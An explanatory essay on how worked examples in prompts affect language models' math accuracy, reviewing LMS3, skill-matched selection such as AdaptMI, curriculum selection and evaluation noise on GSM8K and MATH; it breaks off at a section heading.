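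(The even chances are only an illustration. Greedy decoding doesn't draw tokens at random, but when two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the calculation can decide between them.)

Verma tested the effect of switching prefix caching on and off, a setting that lets software reuse stored work when prompts start with the same text. Across 1,000 GSM8K problems, with greedy decoding and identical prompts, the switch changed the wording of 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs. About 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. At that rate, about 65 of the 1,319 problems would change outcome, around a third of the number that Cheng and colleagues observed. Adding eight examples changes the model's calculation far more than switching caching does, so it could plausibly reverse many more borderline answers even if the examples taught the model nothing.

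*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variance of the difference between two models' results on a problem is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. For 86% accuracy that is 0.12, and the two prompts here give 0.14, so they disagree about as much as two different models typically do. Wang also finds that most of the variance in comparisons between models usually comes from randomness in the models' outputs.

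A control would help to separate the explanations. The researchers could reword the instruction without changing its meaning, or use two different random sets of eight examples, and count how many answers change. If about 183 change here too, the disagreement between the zero-shot and eight-example prompts is weak evidence about the value of examples. If far fewer change, deciding problem by problem whether to include examples may help.

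Cheng and colleagues ran each condition once and reported no error bars, because they expected greedy decoding to give the same result every time on the same hardware. Even if it did, the score would still depend on which problems happen to be in the test. With 183 disagreements, the standard error of the difference between the prompts is

$$\frac{\sqrt{183}}{1319} \approx 0.010,$$

or about 1 point. The result for Llama-3.1-8B therefore makes a gain of 8 points very unlikely, which is how much text-davinci-002 gained from eight examples over "Let's think step by step." It can't exclude a gain or loss of 1 or 2 points. The overall conclusion is stronger than any single comparison, because the same pattern appeared across several model families, two benchmarks and seven selection methods.

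### Base models still depend on the prompt

Cheng and colleagues left out base models, which may have more to gain from examples. When the Russian technology company Yandex evaluated its own and other base models for the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), scores on MATH500 depended strongly on both the quality and the length of the example solutions. Longer solutions generally raised accuracy, although some models benefited more than others. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' 2022 results on GSM8K.

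Yandex then used examples with extended reasoning for its main MATH500 comparison. Its model scored 91.1%, against 81.9% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and 80.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The company had looked for examples that worked well across several models, so less carefully chosen examples would probably give lower scores.

On harder problems Yandex dropped the examples, because they can constrain how long a model reasons. It sampled many answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. With 32 attempts per problem, its model solved 96.7% of AIME 2026, but this measure is much more generous than accuracy on a single attempt. Yandex doesn't report the same test with examples, so it's unclear how much they would have lowered the score.

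Some base models need examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which had done well on MATH500 with examples, scored close to zero in the zero-shot reasoning tests under every setting Yandex tried. The problems and sampling settings differed, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of examples. But it shows that a capable base model can produce almost nothing usable when the prompt doesn't draw out its ability.

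Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They tested base models on MATH500 with two zero-shot instructions, one asking for a boxed answer and the other for a last line starting with "Answer:". They also used a prompt with four short worked examples and no instruction. Finally, they fixed the first one or two tokens of the model's output and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, they chose a paragraph break followed by "Okay" as the opening.

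| Base model | Zero-shot, boxed answer | Zero-shot, "Answer:" line | Four examples | Zero-shot with fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0 | 69.8 | 44.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 86.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20.9 | 19.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.5 | 18.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 63.3 | 53.3 | 66.1 |

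(Scores are percentages averaged over 32 attempts per problem, or four for the last two models. The last column gives the better result where there was more than one.)

Four examples raised the scores of SmolLM3 and Llama by 17 points or more. They didn't clearly help the Olmo and Qwen3 models, for which the choice of instruction often mattered more. The prompt with examples contained no instruction, so the table doesn't show what examples would add to a good instruction.

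Llama's gain seems to be at least partly a formatting effect. Without examples, 94% of its outputs contained no answer that the script could extract, so it would have scored poorly even if its mathematics was good. Qwen2.5-Math, which had trained heavily on mathematical text, already wrote proper solutions without examples. With four short examples, it wrote about 444 tokens per problem instead of 812, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. This would be expected if brief examples cut a model's reasoning short, although the missing instruction may also have contributed.

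The fixed openings had a much larger effect on most of these models. A two-token opening raised Olmo-3-7B from 42.2% to 77.9%, slightly above the 75.0% reached by a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The opening contains no mathematics or method. It lengthened the average output from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but it still helped when the researchers cut both sets of outputs to the same length. Adding a suitable opening after the four examples also raised the Olmo and Qwen3 scores by 16 to 43 points. The models could already solve these problems, but the examples alone had not made them do so.

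Wang, Dravid and colleagues trace the effect to the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts used in a late stage of Olmo's training. They reran a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout, and accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", after which the instruction "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, about the same as the 15% for "Think step by step". In these experiments, a prompt worked because it resembled the text that came before good reasoning in training, regardless of what its words meant.

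Worked examples may help base models in a similar way, by making a certain kind of continuation more likely. Examples with brief solutions lead the model to write brief solutions, which helps if it would otherwise give no answer but hurts if it would have reasoned at length. Whether a fixed opening works also depends on the model's training data, and the researchers found none that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the prompts they tried on it, only those with the four worked examples raised its score much above zero.

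## Choosing one example by similarity and stability, and when to give none

Eight examples left Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K unchanged but altered which problems it solved. If an example really helps with some target problems and hurts with others, a good selection rule could keep the gains and avoid the losses. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a rule, LMS3, in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. LMS3 uses the model's internal values to pick an example for each target, and it gives no example if the best candidate is too far from the target.

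### Problems that one example breaks

Liu and colleagues first ran Llama-3-8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K and MATH without an example, then with one. With the example, the models failed between 1.83% and 34.96% of the problems they had solved without it, depending on the model and the benchmark.

These percentages count only losses. Gains on other problems can offset them, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples. Some losses are also due to chance. The low end of Liu's range is similar to the 2% of answers that went from right to wrong when Verma changed the caching setting.

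Even the high end could be mostly chance if the model samples its answers. Suppose, as in Miller's illustration, that the chance of success $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The model solves half of them in one run. The share that it solves in the first run and fails in the second is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 1/6. A second run with the same prompt would therefore fail

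$$\frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the problems that the first run solved. To find out how much of the 34.96% comes from the example, one would have to compare it with the losses in a second zero-shot run.

Overall scores are better evidence of harm, because chance gains and losses roughly cancel out in them. In a later test by Liu and colleagues, a randomly chosen example lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MATH from 75.8% to 70.2%. The evidence for ChatGPT is inconsistent. They say one example lowered its accuracy on MATH, but in their results table its accuracy rises from 48.2% to 50.3% with a random example and also rises with every other selection method.

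### An example as one step of training

LMS3 builds on the link between prompting and fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues proposed. Let $t$ be the list of numbers that represents the target problem inside the model, and let $h$ be the list that represents the worked example, including its solution. To set its attention weights, a layer scores how relevant each part of the prompt is to the target, then converts the scores with a function called the softmax. Dai and colleagues removed this function "for ease of qualitative analysis", and Liu and colleagues do the same. The layer's output for the target is then roughly

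$$F(t) \approx Vt\,(Kt)^{\top}t + Vh\,(Kh)^{\top}t.$$

$V$ and $K$ are matrices (tables of numbers) from the model's weights. $Vh$ is the content that the example contributes, and the number $(Kh)^{\top}t$ is the example's relevance score. The second term is the example's content multiplied by its score, and the first term is the same calculation for the target.

Both terms end in $t$, so the formula can be rewritten as

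$$F(t) \approx (W_0 + \Delta W)\,t, \qquad W_0 = Vt\,(Kt)^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W = Vh\,(Kh)^{\top}.$$

This linear function multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which is $W_0$ without the example and $W_0 + \Delta W$ with it. When one trains a linear function on a single data point $z$, the change in its weights is also a product of two parts, the gradient of the loss and $z^{\top}$. This change matches $\Delta W$ if $z = Kh$ and the gradient is $Vh$. In this approximation, putting an example in the prompt has the same effect as one training step on the point $Kh$.

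Suppose all the quantities are single numbers, with $V$ and $K$ equal to 1, the target equal to 2 and the example equal to 1. With no example, the weight is $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the output is $4 \times 2 = 8$. The example adds $1 \times 1 = 1$ to the weight, so the output becomes $5 \times 2 = 10$. The model's stored weights stay the same, but the layer behaves as if its weight had risen from 4 to 5.

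### When the step helps

Liu and colleagues then work out whether this change reduces the loss on the target, which is lower when the model gives the correct solution a higher probability. They use influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how one extra training point would change a fitted model. The loss on the target falls if the change in weights that suits the example also suits the target. The further apart the example and target are, the more the changes that suit each can conflict.

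Theorem 1 puts a limit on that conflict. It states that one example lowers the loss on the target if

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\,\lVert \nabla L(t)\rVert > \lVert t-Kh\rVert\,\big(\lVert Vh\rVert + \mu C\big).$$

The double bars give the length of a list of numbers, so $\lVert t-Kh\rVert$ is the distance between the target and the training point that stands for the example. On the left, $\nabla L(t)$ is the gradient of the target's loss, which is large when a small change in the weights would improve the solution a lot. The fraction in front of it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the curvature of the loss varies with direction. On the right, $\mu$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, and $C$ depends only on the target.

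The condition is easiest to meet when the model has a lot to gain on the target, the example is close, and the example's contribution $Vh$ is small. This may also explain why strong models gain little from examples. If a model already solves the target confidently, the left side is close to 0, so hardly any example can meet the condition. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the drops they saw on easy benchmarks may occur because an unnecessary example misleads the model.

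But the condition is only sufficient. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an example that meets it must help, while an example that fails it could help or hurt. Liu and colleagues write that their theorems suggest examples that fail the condition will have a negative effect, but this doesn't follow.

### Scoring the candidates

Two quantities on the right side depend on the example $X$, and LMS3 multiplies them to get a score:

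$$\mathrm{Sim}(X)=\lVert t-Kh\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Stab}(X)=\lVert Vh\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Score}(X)=\mathrm{Sim}(X)\cdot\mathrm{Stab}(X).$$

The names are confusing because low values are good for both. A low Sim means the example is similar to the target, and a low Stab means the model is stable on the example. In the training analogy, $Vh$ is the gradient, and a short gradient means the model already predicts the example's solution well. Liu and colleagues multiply the two scores because adding them would require a scaling constant for each model and dataset.

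One of their test problems asks for the sum of the slope and y-intercept of the line through (7, 8) and (9, 0). The slope is $(0-8)/(9-7) = -4$. Since $8 = -4 \times 7 + 36$, the intercept is 36 and the answer is 32. Suppose a pool of 1,000 solved problems includes these three, with invented values:

| Example | Sim | Stab | Score | Rank by Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find the line through (1, 2) and (3, 10) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4th |
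| B: add the slope and y-intercept of a tangent to a cubic curve | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1st |
| C: add 15 and 27 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 600th |

A has the lowest score, so LMS3 would rank it first. Choosing by Sim alone would give B, which sounds most like the target but involves calculus that the model handles less reliably. C is the most stable but has little to do with lines.

The 2024 preprint says to select the examples with the highest scores, which would reverse this ranking. This is almost certainly a slip, because the derivation just before that instruction calls for low values of both quantities, and the method's next step discards examples with a high Sim.

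The score also leaves out $\mu C$, which the researchers can't measure. Including it gives $2(3 + \mu C)$ for A and $1(8 + \mu C)$ for B, so B is better whenever $\mu C$ is greater than 2. The theorem's bound could therefore rank the candidates differently from LMS3.

### Giving no example

The best candidate in a pool may still be a poor match, and ordinary retrieval would use it anyway. LMS3 checks whether that candidate's Sim is among the smallest in the pool, with a cut-off $\lambda$ such as 1%. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to those in Theorem 1.) In the invented pool, a 1% cut-off allows the ten closest candidates, so A passes.

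Now suppose C had a Stab of 0.9. Its score would be 5.4, the lowest of the three, but the rule would reject it because it ranks 600th for Sim. LMS3 would then give no example, even though A is still available. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, the best-scoring candidate was at 1.19%, just outside the closest 1%. LMS3 rejected it and the model solved the problem without an example, while examples from two other methods led to wrong answers.

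The cut-off is relative, so some candidates always pass. If the whole pool is about geometry and the target is about probability, 1% of the pool still counts as close. An absolute limit would avoid this, but setting one would require the values of the unknown terms in the theorem.

Liu and colleagues run each problem through the model separately to save computation, although in theory the model should read every example together with every target. For GSM8K, with its 1,319 test problems as targets and the other 7,473 problems as the pool of examples, reading every pair together would take about 9.9 million runs instead of 8,792. But with separate runs, the target's representation can't reflect the example that comes before it.

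### Other ways to choose an example

Liu and colleagues compared LMS3 with ten other methods. The simplest picks an example at random. Another, Best-validate, tries each candidate alone on a set of validation problems and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Five of the methods look for problems similar to the target. TF-IDF and BM25 compare the words in the two problems and give more weight to rare words. The other three compare embeddings from T5, BGE-M3 and OpenAI. Without Stab, and with $K$ replaced by the identity matrix, LMS3 also picks the example whose representation is closest to the target's. The main difference is that LMS3 takes its representations from the model that will solve the problem.

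Some evidence suggests that the best example depends on the model. In *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) chose random examples for a task of judging whether sentences were positive or negative. One random selection worked better than another with Llama-2-7B but worse with Llama-2-13B. Their method takes the 30 candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's and ranks them by how predictable each makes the target's text. Liu and colleagues consider this method hard to apply to mathematics and leave it out of their comparison. But it needs only the target's text, and Peng and colleagues also used it for translation, so it could have been a useful comparison.

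Similarity helps much more in classification than in mathematics. Peng and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B, given eight examples, averaged 71.2% on seven language tasks when the examples were random and 76.1% when they were retrieved by similarity. In Liu's tests on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored between 80.2% and 81.7% with the five similarity methods and 81.3% with a random example. One likely reason is that similar sentences often have the same label, while similar word problems rarely have the same answer.

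Another rival uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) used perplexity to choose the wording of zero-shot instructions. With a model of 175 billion weights, one way of asking for the topic of a news article gave 40.9% accuracy and another gave 71.2%. Wordings with low perplexity usually did better, and choosing by perplexity raised accuracy by about 2 points on average. The pattern did not hold for every task, though, and choosing an instruction that sounds familiar is very different from choosing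 a solved problem that the model can learn from.

The influence method measures the effect of an example directly. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, prompted models with many random sets of examples and recorded the accuracy $f(S)$ for each set $S$. The influence of an example $x$ is

$$I(x) = \text{average } f(S) \text{ with } x \text{ in } S \;-\; \text{average } f(S) \text{ without } x.$$

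If prompts that contain an example average 62% and prompts without it average 60%, the example's influence is 2 points. On nine classification and multiple-choice tasks, this method and a close variant had the best average ranks, 2.96 and 2.98, compared with 4.33 for similarity, 4.37 for random choice and 4.59 for perplexity.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and Wong used 400 candidates, each of which appeared in at least 30 sets on average, and tested every set on 200 problems. With ten examples per set, that means 1,200 sets and 240,000 model runs. In mathematics, the model would have to generate a full solution in each run instead of choosing among a few labels. The method also picks the same examples for every target.

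In *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 solve the target problem zero-shot, then retrieved the four examples closest to its reasoning. The model solved the problem again with those examples, and its new reasoning determined the next four. After three rounds, they took the most common answer as final. The examples showed only answers, but the model wrote out its reasoning each time.

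This method scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 37.5% on MATH, compared with 76.1% and 35.6% for similarity retrieval with the same number of votes. Ordinary retrieval can mislead a model into copying an example's answer, and the examples this method chose were less similar to the target. Iterative selection also did better with a single round in a comparison across six benchmarks, only two of them mathematical, so voting alone doesn't explain its advantage.

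### The effect on accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested one example at a time on GSM8K, MATH and MAWPS, a set of 2,373 elementary word problems. These are the scores in percent for most of the methods:

| Method | Llama-2-13B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH | Llama-3-8B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 83.5 | 41.4 | 9.6 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 32.4 |
| Random | 81.6 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 95.1 | 81.3 | 33.0 |
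| Word overlap (BM25) | 81.5 | 41.6 | 9.8 | 93.2 | 80.5 | 33.4 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 80.5 | 41.6 | 10.1 | 96.5 | 80.9 | 34.6 |
| Perplexity | 79.7 | 39.4 | 8.5 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 34.3 |
| Influence | 83.6 | 40.5 | 10.2 | 92.9 | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| Iterative selection | 83.9 | 42.4 | 8.8 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 33.0 |
| LMS3 | 85.4 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

LMS3 scored highest in every column and was the only method that always beat the zero-shot prompt. It beat that prompt by 1.5 to 3.3 points and the best rival in each column by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues don't mark the result for Llama-3-8B on MAWPS as significant in their table, although they write that LMS3 significantly outperformed the other methods on all datasets.

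Llama-3-8B's score on MATH rose from 32.4% zero-shot to 35.3% with LMS3, but part of this 2.9-point gain could come from a zero-shot score that was low by chance. The table gives a margin of ±2.2 points for the zero-shot score and ±0.2 for LMS3. If these margins show how much repeated runs varied, random sampling on all 5,000 test problems would account for at most about 0.7 points. The larger margin suggests that the test used fewer problems or that something else, such as the wording of the instruction, changed between runs. OpenAI embeddings scored 34.6%, 0.7 points below LMS3.

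It is also unclear how much of LMS3's gain comes from choosing better examples and how much from giving none. The other methods always gave an example. When Liu and colleagues turned off the rejection rule, LMS3 sometimes scored below the zero-shot prompt. Llama-3-8B did best with the 1% cut-off and its accuracy fell steadily as they relaxed the rule, while Llama-2-13B's accuracy rose at first and then fell. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to random choice and similarity retrieval, and report how often each method gave no example. It would also use separate validation problems to choose the cut-off, because picking the best of the eight tested cut-offs by test score would exaggerate the gain.

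The problem about the line through (7, 8) and (9, 0) shows how an example can change a model's answer, but it is weak evidence for the theory. Without an example, the model miscalculated the slope as −8 and answered 0. With an example about the midpoint of a line segment, chosen using OpenAI embeddings, it found the right slope but the wrong intercept and answered 24. With an example about the slope of a perpendicular line, chosen using LMS3, it answered 32.

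Best-validate supplied an example about making a piecewise function continuous. Liu and colleagues count its result as an error, but the output they print also ends with 32, so the less relevant example worked just as well in this case.

As the number of examples rose from two to four, most methods kept improving on MAWPS and MATH, but almost all got worse on GSM8K after three. To choose several examples, LMS3 takes the candidates with the best individual scores. A second theorem supports this by treating the effects of the examples as a sum, which doesn't account for two examples that teach the same thing.

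### Whether the theory explains the gains

Several steps in the derivation are doubtful, though the gains could be real even if it is wrong. The derivation removes the softmax, which makes the weights in a real attention layer add up to 1. With the softmax, an example takes weight away from the target and the instruction, but in the simplified formula it only adds its own contribution. The analysis also treats the model as one attention layer that represents each problem as a single vector, whereas a real model has dozens of layers and a separate vector for each token.

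A more basic problem is that $W_0 = Vt(Kt)^{\top}$ contains the target's own representation, so it is different for every target. Liu and colleagues' influence calculation depends on treating $W_0$ as the weights that the model learned in its original training, but those are the same for all targets. The training analogy may still suggest useful quantities to measure, but this mismatch means that Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee anything about a real model.

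Sim and Stab may not measure what their names imply, either. Sim compares $t$ with $Kh$ rather than with $h$, so even an exact copy of the target could have a Sim well above 0. Stab is the size of the example's contribution to the attention layer, and it measures stability only if the training analogy holds. One could test this by having the model solve each candidate several times and checking whether it solves those with a low Stab more reliably. Comparing the full score with Sim alone would show whether Stab improves accuracy.

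More recently, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid the linear simplification by deriving a stability bound for non-linear models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of In-context Learning*. But the bound is about the stability of the training process, so it doesn't support using Stab to choose examples.

### Models whose weights are not public

Computing Sim and Stab requires access to a model's weights and internal values, which companies don't provide for models such as GPT-4. As a workaround, Liu and colleagues let Llama-3-8B choose the examples and gave the same ones to ChatGPT and GPT-4:

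| Method | ChatGPT: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH | GPT-4: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 90.6 | 80.0 | 48.2 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 75.8 |
| Random | 85.8 | 83.9 | 50.3 | 97.6 | 94.6 | 70.2 |
| Best-validate | 83.1 | 83.2 | 51.9 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 71.5 |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 90.1 | 82.8 | 51.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 89.8 | 82.9 | 51.3 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 69.9 |
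| Influence | 87.8 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 97.4 | 95.5 | 70.2 |
| Iterative selection | 90.8 | 84.8 | 50.5 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 74.2 |
| LMS3, using Llama-3-8B | 90.9 | 86.2 | 51.7 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 75.2 |

ChatGPT gained 6.2 points on GSM8K with LMS3, but it gained 3.9 points with a random example. GPT-4 gained at least 3 points on MAWPS with every method. When any example helps about equally, the most likely explanation is that it shows the model how to write its answer.

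On MATH, GPT-4 did best with no example. LMS3 came within 0.6 points of the zero-shot score, a difference too small to be conclusive, while the other methods scored 1.6 to 6.7 points below zero-shot. LMS3 may have lost less because it chose better examples, or because it gave none for many of the target problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning steps may no longer help GPT-4 much and that examples containing program code might be more useful.

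The transfer between models makes LMS3 more practical, but it is in tension with the argument for using the solving model's own representations. If examples chosen with Llama-3-8B also suit GPT-4, the best choice may depend less on the model than Liu and colleagues assume. Selecting examples separately with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, then giving each model the other's examples, would test this.

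## Choosing examples by skill and by solution step

Most of the rules that Liu and colleagues compared select solved problems that resemble the target as a whole. But problems with similar wording can require different methods, and a problem that looks unrelated to the target may contain the same step that the model tends to get wrong. Researchers have therefore tried matching examples by skill and by solution step. Many of these methods have the model make two attempts or use a second model to judge its work, so part of any gain may come from the extra computation rather than the examples.

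One MATH problem shows how the methods differ. It asks for the units digit of $3^1+3^3+3^5+\dots+3^{2009}$. The odd powers of 3 end in 3, 7, 3, 7 and so on, so each consecutive pair has a sum ending in 0. There are $(2009-1)/2+1=1005$ terms, which make 502 pairs with one term left over. That term, $3^{2009}$, ends in 3, so the answer is 3. A model that omits the "+1" counts 1,004 terms, pairs them all and answers 0.

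### Labelling problems by skill

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to name the skill that each training problem in MATH requires. GPT-4 produced about 5,000 names for 7,500 problems, too many to be useful. It then grouped them into 117 broader skills and relabelled the problems.

To solve a new problem, the model first picks one skill from the list. A program then draws eight random examples from the training problems labeled with that skill. The units-digit problem might get the label "modular arithmetic", and one of its examples might be a differently worded problem with a similar method, such as finding the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 7.

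With these examples, GPT-4 scored 53.9% on MATH, compared with 42.2% with a standard fixed set. This is the paper's headline gain of 11.6 points. GPT-4 scored 50.3% with examples from the same broad subject, such as algebra, and also with examples that had the most solution steps. The finer labels therefore added 3.6 points over either simpler rule, about five times the standard error on 5,000 problems. Extra attempts can't explain the 3.6 points, because GPT-4 writes only one solution per problem after choosing the label.

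Didolkar and colleagues compared their method with embedding-based retrieval only on GSM8K with GPT-3.5, not on MATH. Skill matching scored 82.0% and retrieval 76.8%. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, skill matching beat random examples by 1.4 points, which is close to the margin of error.

GPT-4's labels also helped a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 28.4% on MATH with skill-matched examples and 26.1% with examples from the same subject. But a single label per problem can miss another skill the problem requires. In one case, GPT-4 applied the right counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong.

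### Skill-matched examples only for hard problems

Small models gained almost nothing from skill matching in *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), which tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights and gave each model five examples. GPT-4o-mini labelled each problem with up to five skills, which for the units-digit problem were exponentiation, modular arithmetic and sequence analysis. On MATH, every model's score with skill-matched examples was within half a point of its score with a fixed set. *AdaptMI* found that losses on easy problems were cancelling out gains on hard ones.

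Their method, AdaptMI, uses skill-matched examples only on problems that are difficult for the model. The model first solves each problem with the fixed examples. A process reward model, a separate model trained to judge each step of a solution, then scores the steps. A problem counts as difficult if the last step's score or the average score is 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. The model solves difficult problems again with skill-matched examples. For easy problems it keeps the fixed examples, so under greedy decoding its first answer stays the same.

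Suppose a small model counts 1,004 terms in the units-digit problem and the reward model scores that step 0.4. The small model would then try again with three examples on exponentiation and one on each of the other two skills, because exponentiation is first on the list and fills the two spare places. In the AdaptMI+ variant, GPT-4o-mini reads the failed solution and identifies the missing skills. If it identified only sequence analysis, all five examples would be about sequences, and one might show how to count terms.

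The detector is imperfect. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, it flagged 92% of the wrong solutions, but 30% of the solutions it flagged were right. These are the accuracies in percent on each group of MATH problems:

| Model | Problems | Fixed examples | Random examples | Skill-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | difficult | 29.8 | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | easy | 90.2 | 87.6 | 81.0 |
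| Qwen2.5-3B | difficult | 42.9 | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | easy | 92.4 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | difficult | 60.7 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | easy | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.1 |

He et al. compare skill-matched examples with fixed ones, which exaggerates both the gain on difficult problems and the loss on easy ones. They sorted the problems by how well the model did with the fixed examples, so the easy group includes problems that it solved by luck with that prompt. Almost any other prompt would do worse on the easy group and better on the difficult one, and random examples did. Comparing skill-matched examples with random ones avoids most of this bias. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain then shrinks from 5.9 to 4.5 points and the loss from 9.2 to 6.6.

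The same figures help to separate the effect of the examples from that of a second attempt. The model's overall score with fixed examples was 52.8%, which implies that about 62% of the problems counted as difficult. If it had retried those with random examples, it would have scored about

$$0.62 \times 31.2 + 0.38 \times 90.2 \approx 53.6.$$

AdaptMI scored 56.4%. So a second attempt accounts for roughly 0.8 of the 3.6 points gained, and the choice of examples for the rest.

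| MATH score (%) | Fixed examples | AdaptMI | AdaptMI+ | Vote over five solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 44.1 |

The last column shows a strong baseline that needs no skill labels, in which the model solves each problem five times with the fixed examples and gives its most common answer. AdaptMI+ beat this baseline by less than half a point for three of the five models. AdaptMI+ generates at most two solutions per problem, but it also needs an 8-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o-mini. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative, which is to have the reward model pick the best of several solutions.

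AdaptMI+ also uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a flagged solution is wrong before naming missing skills. Some of its gain may come from that judgement, because leaving correct answers alone helps. When He and colleagues repeated the cycle up to ten times, AdaptMI+ gained up to 7.2 points, while drawing new random examples each time gave no steady improvement. This is good evidence that repeated attempts alone aren't enough, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the examples and how much from GPT-4o-mini's judgement.

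The main comparison also lacks a zero-shot score. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B did best on their tests with no examples, so the fixed set may be a weak baseline. Not every model improved on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-1B scored 26.8% with fixed examples, 23.2% with AdaptMI and 26.0% with AdaptMI+.

### Why skill-matched examples can hurt on easy problems

He and colleagues attribute the losses to overthinking, meaning that the extra material leads a model to write longer solutions and make more mistakes. To test this, they sorted MATH problems by how many zero-shot attempts Qwen2.5-3B needed to solve them. This sorting doesn't depend on the fixed examples, so it avoids the bias in the earlier comparison. Skill-matched examples could lower accuracy on problems that took one or two attempts, but they raised it on harder ones. When the problems were sorted by MATH's own difficulty levels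 instead, the differences almost disappeared.

Outputs were longer with skill-matched examples at every level, including those where accuracy rose, so length alone doesn't explain the harm. The two failures the paper describes can also be explained in other ways. One problem asks about a point whose coordinates are both negative. With skill-matched examples, Qwen2.5-7B found the candidates (20, −6) and (−4, −6), then chose (20, −6), which doesn't meet that condition. In the other failure, the model made an error before any overthinking, writing 243 where the algebra gives 242, and then kept working on the faulty equation until it ran out of space.

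A later paper, *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), applies skill matching to fine-tuning, where a model's difficult problems determine which examples it trains on.

### Examples from every difficulty level

Skill matching can still produce five examples that are all easy or all hard. *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking the training problem most similar to the target from each of MATH's five difficulty levels, then shuffling the five. The model writes one solution, as it does with ordinary retrieval, so computation isn't a concern.

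The method barely improved on similarity retrieval. Llama-3-8B scored 20.9% on MATH with random examples, 22.1% with similarity retrieval and 22.6% with the spread of levels. The method beat similarity retrieval on all five models tested, which had 7 to 13 billion weights, but only by 0.1 to 0.5 points, about the size of the standard error. The paper also reports that the improvement over random examples grows from 2% on easier problems to 6% on harder ones, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average gain of 1.5 points.

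Vu and colleagues give no zero-shot scores. Llama-3-8B scored 32.4% on MATH without examples in Liu's tests, but the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Ordering the examples from easy to hard made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B, which scored 4.5% with them ordered and 4.6% with them shuffled.

### An example for the next step

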